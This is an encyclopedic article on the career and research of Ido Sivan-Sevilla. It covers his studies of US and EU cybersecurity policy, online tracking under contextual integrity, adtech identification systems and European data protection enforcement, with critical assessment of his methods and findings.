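# Ido Sivan-Sevilla: career and research on how technology policy is enforced

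## From network security to a doctorate in public policy, 2002–2019

Ido Sivan-Sevilla is a computer scientist and public policy scholar who studies how governments regulate digital technology and how far companies and public bodies obey the rules. In 2026 he became a senior lecturer at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, in a post his curriculum vitae lists under both the school of computer science and the school of public policy (Sivan-Sevilla, 2026).

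Much of his work concerns what happens after a legislature passes a law. Policy implementation is everything that regulators, companies and agencies do to put the law into practice. It includes enforcement, which is the monitoring, investigating and fining that regulators do, and compliance, which is what those bound by the law do to obey it. His doctoral thesis, *Explaining Policy Change in Governing Digital Technology Risks* (Sivan-Sevilla, 2019), gives an American example. In 1996 Congress passed a law on privacy and security standards for health records. Companies complained of cost and complexity, and there were no binding federal standards to comply with until 2003. Amendments in 2009 and 2013 gave the health department stronger enforcement powers.

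A regulatory regime is the whole set of laws, bodies and practices that govern one kind of risk. For health records, it includes the 1996 law, the later rules, the health department and the hospitals' own routines. Sivan-Sevilla would later survey European data protection authorities, the national agencies that enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR is the EU's privacy law and has applied since May 2018.

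### From the air force to public policy

Sivan-Sevilla worked in engineering before he turned to regulation. He earned a degree in computer science at the Technion in Haifa between 2002 and 2005, on a military scholarship, and then served in the Israeli Air Force until 2011. According to an earlier curriculum vitae (Sivan-Sevilla, 2023), he managed information technology at the pilots' academy for two years and then spent four years in the force's technological unit. By the end he was a captain responsible for securing the air force's communications infrastructure, with a team of 11 programmers and consultants and a budget of $7 million. He spent the next seven months as a product manager at NextNine, an industrial cybersecurity company, and a year leading cybersecurity projects in the Prime Minister's Office.

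In 2012 he left for the University of Minnesota on a Fulbright scholarship to take a master's degree in public policy. His thesis compared whistleblowing in the United States and Israel. In the summer of 2013 he worked in Congress as a legislative assistant to Ami Bera, a representative from California.

He began his doctorate at the Hebrew University in August 2014 under David Levi-Faur, a political scientist who studies regulation. For the first two years he also belonged to a research group that set up honeypots, decoy computers that record what intruders do. From 2016 to 2018 he was a fellow at the Institute for National Security Studies (INSS) at Tel Aviv University.

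In his thesis, subtitled *Longitudinal Analysis of US and EU Cybersecurity and Privacy Policy Regimes*, Sivan-Sevilla asked how the United States and the European Union came to govern cybersecurity and privacy risks as they do, and why their arrangements changed over time and differed between sectors. He started with a problem, rather than a single law as most earlier scholars had, and traced the statutes, orders and agency rules that applied to it. No single law governs cybersecurity in either place, so a study of one law would miss most of the regime. The work resulted in three articles, all of which he wrote alone.

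### Security and privacy in US policy

For the first study, Sivan-Sevilla collected 63 federal policies from 1968 to 2018, including statutes, executive orders, agency guidelines and court rulings. He classified each by its purpose (regulating the government's own collection of information, or protecting vital computer systems) and by the privacy safeguards it contained.

He sorted the policies into three classes. A 2008 amendment to the law on foreign intelligence let the government intercept international communications without probable cause to believe the target was a foreign agent, and he counted it as harming privacy for the sake of security. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 permitted surveillance but made investigators justify it and limit what they gathered about innocent people, so he counted it as a compromise. A 2002 law on the security of federal networks served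 both privacy and security, and he called such policies complementary.

Security and privacy conflicted in 38 of the 63 cases, of which 21 harmed privacy and 17 were compromises. Compromises prevailed until 1989. Between 1993 and 2012, policy moved steadily against privacy, at first because new telephone switches and encryption made wiretapping harder, and then because of the attacks of September 11, 2001. The record is mixed after 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents on the National Security Agency's surveillance programmes.

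The outcome also depended on how officials made policy. Congress debated rules for criminal investigations in the open, with industry and civil liberties groups taking part, and often reached a compromise. The executive branch dominated policy on foreign intelligence and worked largely in secret. Privacy interests prevailed there only twice, in 1978 and 2015, each time after a scandal. Companies did not support privacy consistently. In the 1990s they fought a government plan for breakable encryption, which threatened their sales abroad, but they also resisted privacy rules for their own handling of data.

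The count deserves some caution because it gives a 2017 statement by the National Security Agency the same weight as the Patriot Act, and the harms include two proposals, from 1995 and 1996, that Congress rejected. The sorting looks fairly stable, though, because two independent coders repeated it with five conflicts, which they settled by discussion. In a related chapter, INSS's *The State as a Double Agent*, Sivan-Sevilla classified 86 federal laws and regulations from 1967 to 2016 and again found shifts towards national security in three periods. Since the author and much of the material are the same, this result is a check on the selection of policies but hardly an independent confirmation.

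### Why some sectors face stricter rules

Risk scholars commonly hold that how officials describe, or frame, a danger shapes what they do about it. In *Framing and governing cyber risks*, Sivan-Sevilla tested this idea on 30 federal cybersecurity policies issued between 1996 and 2018. He picked out 463 key sentences and coded them into ten categories. Three categories, adapted from the risk scholar Ortwin Renn, cover framing: what officials took the problem to be, what damage they expected and how serious they judged it. He drew the other seven from the policies themselves. They cover action, such as who makes decisions, what companies must report and how the government monitors them, and they account for 339 of the sentences.

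Sivan-Sevilla found that the most alarming language accompanied lenient rules, which suggests that framing did not drive policy. Officials writing about critical infrastructure, the systems on which national security and public health depend, spoke of terrorism and compared the possible consequences to those of weapons of mass destruction. Yet they gave private owners, who ran about 85 per cent of this infrastructure, wide discretion over how to protect it. A 1998 presidential directive made market incentives the first choice and reserved regulation for material market failures. Health and financial companies, by contrast, faced regulators with growing powers to monitor and enforce. The rest of the digital economy was governed through incentives and self-regulation.

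He attributes this to path dependence, the tendency of early decisions to make later departures difficult. Each sector began with a particular division of labour between government and business, and later policies kept to it even as attacks grew more sophisticated.

Three sectors under one government are enough to show that the level of alarm about a sector need not match the level of compulsion. They are weaker evidence that early institutions explain the difference, because other things, such as an industry's lobbying strength, also persist for decades. Sivan-Sevilla worked from policy texts and did no interviews because he wanted the framing officials had finally agreed on, so he could not see the framings they had argued over beforehand.

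### Process tracing and European certification

The third study concerns a problem for anyone who buys a smart thermostat. The device may be easy to hack, and the buyer cannot tell, as *Uncovering the Complex Dynamics Shaping EU Cybersecurity Policy* (2022), the Azrieli Foundation's popular account of the research, explains. One remedy is certification, in which a laboratory tests the product against a standard and a certification body vouches for the result. The EU created a common framework for such certificates in its Cybersecurity Act of 2019. In *Europeanisation on demand*, Sivan-Sevilla (2020) sought to explain why policymakers who had promised fundamental change produced a regime so similar to the old one.

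His method was process tracing, which means reconstructing one case step by step and asking at each step which explanation the evidence fits. The researcher first writes down the rival explanations, then works out what traces each would have left behind, and only then goes looking for them. In the thesis version Sivan-Sevilla had three candidates:

- If member states had shaped the outcome, he expected to find their objections on record, new veto powers in their hands and changes to the legal text that they had asked for.
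- If the European Commission had been after a larger role for the EU, he expected its choice of battles during the negotiations to reveal this.
- If private interests had mattered, he expected to see what they stood to gain in their position papers.

His analysis starts in 1997, when European states first agreed to recognise one another's security certificates. The published article draws on 41 documents (40 in the thesis chapter) and 18 interviews. He interviewed people from EU institutions and agencies, certification bodies, testing laboratories, manufacturers and industry associations, and stopped when their answers began to repeat.

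Sivan-Sevilla found support for all three explanations, which together describe a bargain. National governments kept their existing arrangements and gained more control over private certification bodies. The Commission strengthened its position by treating cybersecurity as a matter for the single market. Industry got new routes to certification and did not oppose the tighter national control. He called the result "Europeanisation on demand", meaning integration that goes only as far as national authorities allow. The text of the Act is consistent with this, since its first article leaves the member states' powers over defence and national security untouched.

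Process tracing can establish the order of events, and it can rule out an explanation when evidence that the explanation requires is missing. The amount of evidence matters less than how well it distinguishes between explanations, so one memo may settle a question that forty reports could not. But the method doesn't measure how much each cause contributed. A single case also can't show what would have happened if the member states had held no veto, or whether the same bargain would emerge in another field.

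Another weakness of this study is that Sivan-Sevilla had limited access to official documents on the positions of governments and the Commission, so part of his case rests on anonymous interviews. He took agreement between interviewees from different camps as confirmation, which is reasonable, but people who sat through the same negotiations may also have come away with the same story. He used the material in his thesis to explain why private certification bodies came under public control, and in the article to test theories of European integration.

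In its 2026 proposal to revise the Act, the European Commission listed the "stalled implementation" of the certification framework among four main problems. This is consistent with Sivan-Sevilla's diagnosis but does not prove it, because the framework could have stalled for reasons other than national control.

### A regulatory model for Israel

At INSS, Sivan-Sevilla worked on proposals for regulating cyberspace in Israel with Gabi Siboni, whom he thanks in his thesis as a mentor. Their first essay, *Israeli Cyberspace Regulation*, which INSS published in January 2017, treated the state as society's risk manager and compared the American, European and Israeli approaches. INSS published the full proposal, *Regulation in Cyberspace*, as a memorandum in April 2019.

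Siboni and Sivan-Sevilla argued that a market failure leads companies to spend too little on cybersecurity. A company bears only part of the damage from a cyberattack, and its customers reward new features more than good protection. Attackers can then use the poorly protected company to reach state targets. They surveyed regulation in the United States, Britain, France, Germany, the European Union and Israel, and concluded that none of them systematically regulated ordinary businesses to protect national security. They therefore looked at environmental protection and nuclear energy, where private companies are also the first line of defence against a public danger. They thought Israel's environmental regulation was the best foundation for regulating businesses' cybersecurity.

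Their model has three parts. Defence bodies such as the army and the Mossad would regulate themselves, under periodic internal review. The state would impose binding rules wherever a cyberattack could do significant damage to national security. Incentives such as tax breaks and a market for cyber insurance would encourage other organisations to protect themselves. To start that market, the state would offer insurers a guarantee against a mass attack, and a new law would require all organisations to report significant attacks so that insurers had the data they need to set prices.

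The most original measure in the binding part uses Israel's existing Business Licensing Law. A company applying for or renewing a licence would have to check whether an attack on it could harm national security. Projects above a certain threshold would also have to submit a cyber resilience review before receiving the licence. Separately, the state would look for central points where a little intervention protects many businesses, such as internet hosts and the software that clears credit card payments.

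One of the incentives Siboni and Sivan-Sevilla wanted, an exemption from liability for organisations that share information about threats, partly conflicts with Sivan-Sevilla's first doctoral study. In the United States, Congress had passed an information-sharing law in 2015 only after adding liability waivers for companies, and Sivan-Sevilla had classed that law as harmful to privacy. He objected to the government collecting data without a court order, whereas the Israeli proposal concerned sharing between organisations. The extent of the conflict would depend on what personal data the shared information contained and who could see it.

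A more practical difficulty with the licensing scheme was that businesses apparently did not always obey the existing law. Among other recommendations, the two authors asked the Ministry of the Economy to strengthen its enforcement to improve compliance.

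## Cornell Tech and the study of online tracking, 2019–2025

In August 2019 Sivan-Sevilla moved to New York as a postdoctoral fellow at the Digital Life Initiative, a research programme at Cornell Tech, Cornell University's campus in the city. He stayed until December 2020. His curriculum vitae lists his project as "Accountable Information Use" and his host as Helen Nissenbaum, a professor of information science. Nearly all his later work on tracking draws on her theory of privacy. For his doctorate he had mostly read policy documents, but he now recorded what happened when a browser opened a web page.

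### Contextual integrity

Nissenbaum's theory, contextual integrity, holds that privacy is the flow of information in keeping with the norms of its social context. A doctor may pass a patient's symptoms to a specialist but not to the patient's employer. The information moves in both cases, so secrecy can't be what separates them. Five parameters describe any flow:

- the sender
- the recipient
- the subject, meaning the person the information is about
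- the type of information
- the transmission principle, meaning the condition under which the information passes, such as confidentiality or consent

Changing one of them can be enough to break a norm. In the doctor's case only the recipient changes.

Compliance with American privacy law mostly depends on whether a company disclosed its practices and the user agreed. In Nissenbaum's theory, consent is just one possible transmission principle. Someone who clicks "accept" on a health site may have agreed to a flow of data that health care norms would forbid.

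### Following a browser between sites

A third-party tracker is a company other than the site being visited that records the visitor's activity there. To build a profile, it needs persistent identification, which means recognising the same browser or person over time or across websites. The most common tool is a cookie ID, a long, random-looking string that the tracker gives the browser. The browser stores the string and sends it back whenever it loads something from the same tracker. The alternative is fingerprinting, in which a script reads details such as fonts, graphics and audio settings until the combination is distinctive enough to identify the browser. Fingerprinting stores nothing on the user's machine, so deleting cookies doesn't stop it.

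In *Unaccounted Privacy Violation* (2020), Sivan-Sevilla, Chu and colleagues looked for cookie IDs that crossed from one social context to another. They presented the work at PrivacyCon, the Federal Trade Commission's privacy conference. They used OpenWPM, a version of Firefox that logs cookies and requests, to visit the five most popular sites in news, in health and in education. They ran six experiments, one for each possible order of the three fields, and cleared the browser's cookies between experiments but not during them.

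They counted a cookie as an ID if its value was 8 to 100 characters long, stayed the same throughout an experiment and differed clearly between experiments. The last condition excludes values such as language settings, which are similar in every fresh browser.

On average, about a third of the trackers used the same ID in more than one context, with a range of 21 to 42 per cent. The order of visits seemed to matter. On news sites, 69 trackers identified the browser across contexts when it had come from health sites, compared with 40 when it had come from education sites. The researchers concluded that trackers on health sites were the most likely to follow people elsewhere. In a press release that Newswise carried, Sivan-Sevilla said that health data attract advertisers because they are so sensitive and revealing.

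The finding about health is weaker than the one about the overall share. The researchers ran each order only once, and did all six runs on one day. In the first experiment, 52 of the 57 cross-context trackers linked the same two sites, Forbes and WebMD, so the health finding may largely be due to WebMD. A shared ID shows only that a tracker could link two visits, because a browser that accepts third-party cookies automatically returns them wherever the same tracker is present. The researchers acknowledged that they couldn't see what advertisers did with the data.

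### Seven hundred sites in seven contexts

Sivan-Sevilla was at Maryland by the time of the larger follow-up. *Web Privacy based on Contextual Integrity* (Sivan-Sevilla and Poudel, 2024) used OpenWPM to visit 700 sites, the 100 most popular in each of seven contexts, seven times a day, starting each time with a different context. The abstract says the crawl lasted 27 days, but the methods section says 28, and the main tables report averages across 25 days.

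They tightened the test for an ID cookie by requiring a lifetime of more than 90 days and checking each candidate by hand against the tracker's privacy policy. To find fingerprinting, they searched for browser functions that are at least 16 times as common in known fingerprinting scripts as in other scripts.

They built network graphs from these matches. Each website is a point, and a line joins two sites if a tracker recognised the browser on both. Some graphs also show the trackers as points between the sites. The table gives the averages for cookie IDs. Its last column, on containers, comes from the same graphs.

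| Starting context | Trackers that identified the browser in other contexts | Sites linked to other contexts | Sites linked within the context | Containers needed within the context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News and media | 184 | 57% | 81% | 67 |
| Finance | 186 | 43% | 75% | 56 |
| Health | 147 | 39% | 63% | 48 |
| LGBTQ | 131 | 30% | 57% | 47 |
| E-commerce | 137 | 29% | 58% | 40 |
| Education | 101 | 24% | 67% | 52 |
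| Adult | 57 | 9% | 32% | 13 |

In the later study, which had a larger sample, health sites no longer stand out much. They rank third both by number of trackers and by share of sites linked to other contexts. The two studies are not strictly comparable, since the earlier one also opened inner pages and the later one opened only homepages.

A few well-known companies did most of the linking within each context, and Google's DoubleClick led in all of them. Linking between contexts was spread over many smaller trackers, and in six of the seven contexts none covered more than about a fifth of the connected sites. Blocking a few large companies would therefore leave much of the cross-context identification in place. Adult sites had the fewest cross-context trackers, but 56 per cent of those recognised the browser in all the other contexts, compared with 20 to 34 per cent elsewhere.

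Between a tenth and a fifth as many trackers used fingerprinting as used cookie IDs. In the crawls that Sivan-Sevilla and Poudel compared, an average of 259 trackers linked contexts by cookie alone, 24 by fingerprint alone, and 13 by both. Fingerprinting still connected 62 sites that cookies had not.

Sivan-Sevilla and Poudel also used the graphs to find how many Firefox containers a context needs. Containers keep cookies separate, so that a tracker can't read in one what it stored in another, but they don't prevent fingerprinting. The number needed is the graph's chromatic number, which is the fewest colours that can be assigned to the sites so that no two joined sites share one. For news it was 67 on average, and keeping a context apart from the other six took eight more containers. The numbers are high because one tracker that uses the same ID on fifty sites joins every pair of them, and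 so requires fifty containers by itself. With 67 containers for 100 sites, it would be simpler for the browser to isolate every site.

Sivan-Sevilla and Poudel describe their results as a lower bound. They did not fully count cookie syncing, in which trackers exchange their IDs for the same user, and they missed IDs that a tracker encrypts differently on each site. All the visits came from one server in Virginia, so the figures cover only American browsing.

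### The suppliers behind the news

News sites had the most cookies and third parties of any context. One reason, according to the University of Maryland's *Information Integrity Projects* page, is that news outlets tend to depend on display advertising, which relies on collecting personal data. In *Probing the third-party infrastructure of digital news on the Web*, Sivan-Sevilla and Poudel (2025) asked whether this tracking infrastructure could help distinguish reliable sites from unreliable ones without any analysis of their articles.

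They took their labels from NewsGuard, a company whose journalists score news sites for credibility and transparency. They visited 5,478 sites daily for seven months in 2024 and drew a tree for each visit, with the site at the root, the companies it contacts on the first level, and the companies those contact below. They then trained a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, on the shape of these request trees and how they changed.

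Trustworthy sites contacted an average of 44 outside domains, and untrustworthy ones 20. The two authors think this is because unreliable sites are short of resources and built simply to spread content. Readers who choose a more reliable newspaper will therefore usually be exposed to more third parties. The result contrasts with earlier research by Catherine Han and colleagues, who found that misinformation sites relied heavily on certain advertising networks.

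The best model classified 72 per cent of cases correctly, on data in which trustworthy and untrustworthy sites were equally common. Of the 4,660 sites used for that model, about one in five was untrustworthy. At that ratio, the same error rates would make more than half of the model's warnings false. Sivan-Sevilla and Poudel propose the model as a supplement to other methods, especially for sites near NewsGuard's dividing line, but they did not test it separately on those sites.

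### The advertising industry's turn to privacy

Adtech companies, whose systems target, sell and measure online advertising, had meanwhile begun to promote themselves as respecting privacy. Sivan-Sevilla and his doctoral student Patrick Parham studied these claims with Lee McGuigan of the University of North Carolina.

Scholars use "digital resignation" for the feeling of users who have given up on protecting their data. In *The after party* (2023), McGuigan, Sarah Myers West, Sivan-Sevilla and Parham applied the idea to companies. They argued that the industry had resigned itself to privacy as a requirement while still depending on identifying consumers, which they called "cynical resignation". One of its tactics is "party-hopping", a shift from third-party data to data that a company can call first-party because it has a direct relationship with the customer. They expected the largest technology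 companies to benefit, because those companies hold the most first-party data and have the computing power to model what is missing.

*Private attributes*, also written with Yan Shvartzshnaider that year, examined proposals by Meta, Google and Apple for measuring whether an advertisement led to a sale. The companies treated privacy as anonymity, limited access to individuals' information and an end to third-party tracking. Under contextual integrity, these protections are not enough, because a system can keep every patient anonymous and still use visits to a health site to sell things.

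The most detailed of these papers is Sivan-Sevilla, Parham and McGuigan (2025), *‘Cookie-less’ identification for/against privacy?*, which tests the industry's claim that its replacements for third-party cookies protect users. It draws five concerns about cookies from 67 earlier studies: tracking across sites, tracking over long periods, weak opt-outs, poor transparency and targeting by sensitive traits. It then applies this list to three systems.

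Unified ID 2.0, from the advertising company The Trade Desk, starts when a reader logs in to a participating site with an email address and agrees to targeted advertising. An operator scrambles the address into a fixed identifier, then encrypts that identifier into a different token for each publisher. Bidders for the advertising space receive keys that let them match the tokens to people they want to reach. LiveRamp's RampID and Google's Customer Match start instead with customer lists that advertisers upload.

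The authors found some progress. Fewer companies can follow a user across sites, and all three systems have an opt-out, though publishers may refuse content to those who use it. But tracking over time gets worse, because people change their email address much less often than they clear their cookies. Targeting by sensitive traits also gets easier. An advertiser on a platform that bans targeting by race can sort its own customer list by race, upload the result and ask the platform to find similar people.

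These conclusions come from technical documents, public code and trade reporting. The companies' answers to direct questions added little. The evidence therefore shows what the systems permit, but it doesn't show how many advertisers sort their lists by race, though the paper cites earlier research that found uploaded lists that broke platform rules.

The expected end of third-party cookies has not happened. Apple and Mozilla restricted them in their browsers, but Google, whose Chrome had 65 per cent of the market in August 2024, kept them after repeatedly promising to restrict them and backing out. In June 2025 VideoWeek (2025) thought publishers were unlikely to scrap their alternatives. The British publisher Reach was earning over 40 per cent of its digital revenue from advertising based on first-party data, up from about 20 per cent in 2021. Chrome users may therefore end up being identified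 both through third-party cookies and through the alternatives.

### A model for regulators

In the 2025 paper, Sivan-Sevilla and his co-authors concluded that regulators would have to limit what advertisers may collect and infer. *Regulatory CI*, which he wrote with Sebastian Benthall of New York University's law school, addresses how a regulator could decide such limits. It starts from the failure of notice and consent, an approach Sivan-Sevilla had also criticised in a 2022 comment to the Federal Trade Commission, and proposes that regulators model information flows and their social effects mathematically.

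A context in their model consists of purposes, roles, the goals of people in each role, types of information, and norms. Each norm specifies Nissenbaum's five parameters. The model represents actual information flows as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which points stand for variables and arrows for direct influence. Each variable has a probability distribution that depends on the variables pointing to it. The diagram shows what someone could infer about one variable from another, even if nobody shares that information directly. Benthall and Sivan-Sevilla add decisions and payoffs, which makes the diagram a game between several players.

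They can then define two terms that are easy to confuse:

- **Legitimacy** is a property of norms. Suppose that everyone follows the norms and otherwise pursues their own ends, until nobody can do better by changing course alone. The norms are legitimate if this equilibrium achieves the purposes of the context.
- **Appropriateness** is a property of flows. A flow is appropriate if it conforms to the norms.

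A company can therefore obey every norm in a context whose norms are bad. A game may also have several equilibria, only some of which serve the context's purposes, and a regulator would need a reason to expect a particular one.

The model is meant for adaptive regulation, in which a regulator keeps revising its rules as it learns instead of waiting for a scandal. Benthall and Sivan-Sevilla describe three learning cycles that run in parallel. In the first, regulators, companies, researchers and civil society groups model the risks of a new data flow and open the model to public comment. In the second, the regulator monitors whether real flows follow the norms, for example by logging trackers as the Cornell and Maryland studies did. In the third, the regulator tests its own instruments, such as consent notices, and corrects the model if its predictions fail. This requires an agency that can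 ban flows and impose large fines. European data protection authorities have such a mandate, but the Federal Trade Commission would need new powers.

### The Cambridge Analytica case

Benthall and Sivan-Sevilla apply their proposal to the 2018 Cambridge Analytica scandal. The whistleblower Christopher Wylie revealed that the British consulting firm had obtained the data of 87 million Facebook users without their consent. A third-party app had collected information from people who took a personality survey and from their Facebook friends. Political campaigns used the resulting profiles to target ads at particular voters.

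An imagined committee first names the context, elections, and its purpose, which is to choose representatives legitimately. This requires voters to be autonomous, which the committee defines as not being manipulated. It then draws the situation as the user sees it, with two decisions that don't depend on each other. In one, she decides how to use social media and enjoys the result. In the other, an advertiser shows her a political advertisement and she reacts.

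The true diagram has two more arrows. Her personality, which shapes her reaction to advertising, also shapes her activity on social media. The advertiser can see that activity, so it can choose the message that will work best on someone like her. If she knew this, she might post less, because her best use of social media depends on what the advertiser will do with the information. She doesn't know, so she can't protect herself. The committee adopts a norm that no social media activity may flow to political advertisers.

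In the second cycle, social media companies register the interfaces through which outsiders can obtain data, and political advertisers declare their sources. Monitors then notice that some advertisers earn much more from groups that use social media heavily. If advertisers were following the norm, their earnings from a group should not be related to how much it uses social media, so the regulator investigates. In the third cycle, surveys show that people who took the personality test had no idea what their consent made possible, and the regulator concludes that notice and consent is the wrong instrument here.

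The example explains the method clearly but overstates how well it would work. Benthall and Sivan-Sevilla already knew about the scandal when they had the committee draw the hidden arrows, whereas a real committee in 2014 would have had to think of them. The warning signal is also ambiguous, because heavy users of social media may be younger, and an advertiser could target them by age without any forbidden data. Benthall and Sivan-Sevilla call the application simple and speculative. They add that realistic models would be hard to compute and that companies hold much of the data, so regulators would need researchers or "civic technologies", community-built tools for outside scrutiny.

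### Could the theory help the companies?

Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, raises a more basic worry in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025). He predicts that if courts adopted contextual integrity as a legal standard, even neutral judges would tend to favour companies that want more data.

Diamantis expects the protected zone to shrink over many cases because of how the theory treats new technology. A judge would first look for an older context that resembles the new one, as scholars once compared search engines to public libraries. An information flow that breaks the older context's norms is suspect, but the judge may still find it acceptable if it serves the context's purposes or wider moral and political values. Both steps are open to argument, and a company that is often in court and has better lawyers can take advantage of this.

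In the tracking studies, Sivan-Sevilla and his co-authors take it as obvious that following someone from a health site to a shop does not serve health. A tracker's lawyers could reply that targeted advertisements help patients discover treatments. That argument is consistent with the theory, so a judge would have to weigh it.

*Regulatory CI* does not discuss Diamantis, but one can infer an answer from it. The regulator would settle the purposes and norms after public comment and before any dispute began, so a company could not then choose the most convenient analogy. The company would also have to support its claims with data. If targeted advertisements helped patients, that should show up in measurements of their health.

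This answers only part of the objection, because the same imbalance can reappear when the model is built. Companies know their own systems and can pay people to model them, and the proposal gives them a role in the process. A model with many assumptions can be disputed as much as a legal analogy, and fewer people can follow the argument. Benthall and Sivan-Sevilla recognise that regulators often lack expertise and that industry may capture them. They suggest fellowships for outside experts and better protection for whistleblowers, which would help. But a company that lost before the regulator could still appeal to the kind of judge Diamantis has in mind.

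## Research at Maryland on who enforces technology law, 2021–2025

In 2021 Sivan-Sevilla became an assistant professor at the University of Maryland's College of Information. There he continued his tracking studies of what companies do with personal data. He also began studying the bodies that are supposed to restrain those companies, starting with Europe's data protection authorities.

Under the GDPR, a few authorities imposed record fines while others seemed reluctant to punish serious violations, though some scholars had expected the law to replace national habits with a strict European style of enforcement. Sivan-Sevilla tried to explain why authorities differed in *Data Protection Gatekeepers post-GDPR*, a conference paper he published in 2022 as *Varieties of Enforcement Strategies post-GDPR*.

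### Strategy and action

Sivan-Sevilla measured the authorities' strategies, meaning their choices about how to enforce, separately from their actions. Recent comparisons of the authorities had relied on the number and size of their fines. He thought this a poor guide, because an overloaded authority may fine rarely whatever its intentions, and some countries may have more serious violations than others.

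He learned what those choices are from 16 interviews with people at NGOs, authorities, universities and media outlets. From these he built a scale with two dimensions. An authority gets a point for each practice it follows, and usually half a point if it does so only sometimes:

- **Monitoring:** it accepts complaints from anyone, handles every complaint, starts investigations on its own initiative, and extends them beyond the original complaint.
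- **Coercion:** it fines without offering a second chance, fines without a prior warning, gave companies no grace period when the GDPR took effect, and publishes the names of companies it investigates.

Sivan-Sevilla approached 31 national authorities and 16 German regional ones, and spent about a year following up. He got complete responses from 18, made up of 17 national authorities and the regional one in Hamburg. For 15 of these authorities, he also had data on their actions in 2019 and 2020. He later described the response as 18 out of 31, counting Hamburg as a national authority.

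Ten of the 18 scored at least two out of four on both dimensions, which he classed as a high-deterrence strategy. The authorities' actions were milder. Nine of the 15 authorities investigated about a third of complaints or fewer, and 11 used fines in less than half of their enforcement decisions. The other decisions were warnings, reprimands, orders to comply and bans on processing data.

The table gives his data for eight authorities.

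| Authority | Monitoring (0–4) | Coercion (0–4) | Investigations as share of complaints | Fines as share of decisions | Technical experts | Says it has enough resources | Budget linked to fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 4 | 2 | 50% | 16% | 25 | Yes | No |
| Bulgaria | 1 | 1.5 | 74% | 77% | 7 | No | Yes |
| Hamburg | 2 | 1 | 80% | 51% | 7 | No | Yes |
| Slovakia | 3 | 3 | 61% | 47% | 2 | No | Yes |
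| Belgium | 3 | 3 | 18% | 46% | 5 | No | No |
| Czech Republic | 3 | 0 | 3% | 83% | 4 | No | No |
| Netherlands | 3 | 2 | 0.2% | 24% | 4 | No | No |
| Romania | 3 | 3 | 8% | 9% | 1 | No | No |

### France and Bulgaria

In *To Save Society from Digital Tech, Enable Scrutiny* (2023), an essay in the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*, Sivan-Sevilla compared France and Bulgaria to show how much authorities differ. He wrote that the French authority proactively looks for violations and punishes them strictly, while the Bulgarian authority monitors passively and hesitates to act.

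His data support only part of this. France's regulator has the highest monitoring score and the most technical experts, but it got only two points for coercion and fined in 16 per cent of its decisions. Its average fine was more than €10 million. Bulgaria's regulator described a lenient strategy, but also told him that it opens investigations on its own initiative. It investigated and fined far more often than France's, with an average fine of about €24,000. France was therefore stricter in how broadly it monitored and how much it fined, but it acted less often.

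Sivan-Sevilla had pointed out the Bulgarian puzzle in a plain-language summary, the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Trends in Privacy Enforcement* (2021). He suspected that Bulgaria's authority fined so often because its budget depended on the fines it collected, but thought a case study was needed to find out. The pattern may extend beyond Bulgaria, since Hamburg and Slovakia also reported a link between budgets and fines, and of the 15 authorities only these three combined frequent investigations with frequent fines. Three cases can't prove a financial motive, but they give more reason to investigate one than Bulgaria alone does.

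### Fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis

Eighteen cases are few for a conventional statistical model. Sivan-Sevilla used fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis (fsQCA), a method associated with the sociologist Charles Ragin. It is used to find combinations of conditions under which an outcome regularly occurs, rather than to estimate how much each factor contributes, and it allows for several combinations leading to the same outcome.

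The researcher first converts each measurement into a degree of membership in a set, from 0 (fully outside) to 1 (fully inside). For the set of authorities with high technical expertise, Sivan-Sevilla put the lower limit at two experts, the halfway point at six and the upper limit at 12. He assumed the lower limit but based the halfway point on interviews with former officials, which suggested that six full-time experts let an authority take on more complex technical issues.

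He tested four conditions:

- whether the authority said its resources were sufficient
- how many technical experts it had
- whether its budget depended on fines
- how much public attention data protection received, measured by the yearly number of articles mentioning it in up to four news sources

An authority's membership score for a combination of conditions is its lowest score on any of those conditions. If it scores 0.8 on "many experts" and 0.6 on "enough money", it scores 0.6 on the two together.

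Let x be a case's membership in the combination and y its membership in the outcome. If the combination is sufficient for the outcome, no case should have an x higher than its y. Consistency measures how nearly this is true, and coverage measures how much of the outcome the combination accounts for:

Consistency = Σ min(x, y) / Σ x

Coverage = Σ min(x, y) / Σ y

Here is an invented example with four cases.

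| Invented case | x | y | min(x, y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| D | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Sum | 2.6 | 2.5 | 2.3 |

Consistency is 2.3 / 2.6, or 0.88, and coverage is 2.3 / 2.5, or 0.92. Cases B and D lower the consistency because they belong more to the combination than to the outcome. Sivan-Sevilla required a consistency of at least 0.8, so this combination would pass. He also applied a second test to exclude combinations that fit an outcome and its opposite equally well.

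### Authorities without the means

Two opposite combinations of conditions led to wide monitoring. France, Poland and the United Kingdom had experts, sufficient resources and budgets that didn't depend on fines. Belgium, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands, Romania and Slovakia lacked both experts and resources but still chose wide monitoring. Since 12 of the 18 authorities scored three or more for monitoring, capacity seems to be a poor predictor of who chooses it. Sivan-Sevilla concluded that factors he hadn't measured must influence the choice. None of his conditions explained coercion, and public attention had no clear connection with strictness.

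Capacity mattered more for whether an authority carried out its strategy. Sivan-Sevilla scored strategy and action on the same scale from 0 to 1, then added the gap between monitoring and investigations to the gap between coercion and fines. He counted a total of at least 1 as a mismatch. Belgium, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands and Romania had a mismatch, few experts, insufficient resources and no income from fines. He adds Slovakia in his text but rightly leaves it out of his results table, since the Slovak authority's budget depends on fines and it investigated most of its complaints.

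The Czech authority fits the explanation badly. It investigated little, as expected of an understaffed authority, but it fined in 83 per cent of its decisions despite having the most lenient approach to sanctions. The formula doesn't capture this because it doesn't account for the direction of each gap. Of the eight authorities with a high-deterrence strategy and data on their actions, that leaves those of Belgium, the Netherlands and Romania as strict authorities that apparently lacked the means. Sivan-Sevilla writes "many" in his abstract, which somewhat overstates the number. Estonia's authority counts against the explanation, since it reported sufficient resources and a fairly strict strategy but fined in only 5 per cent of its decisions.

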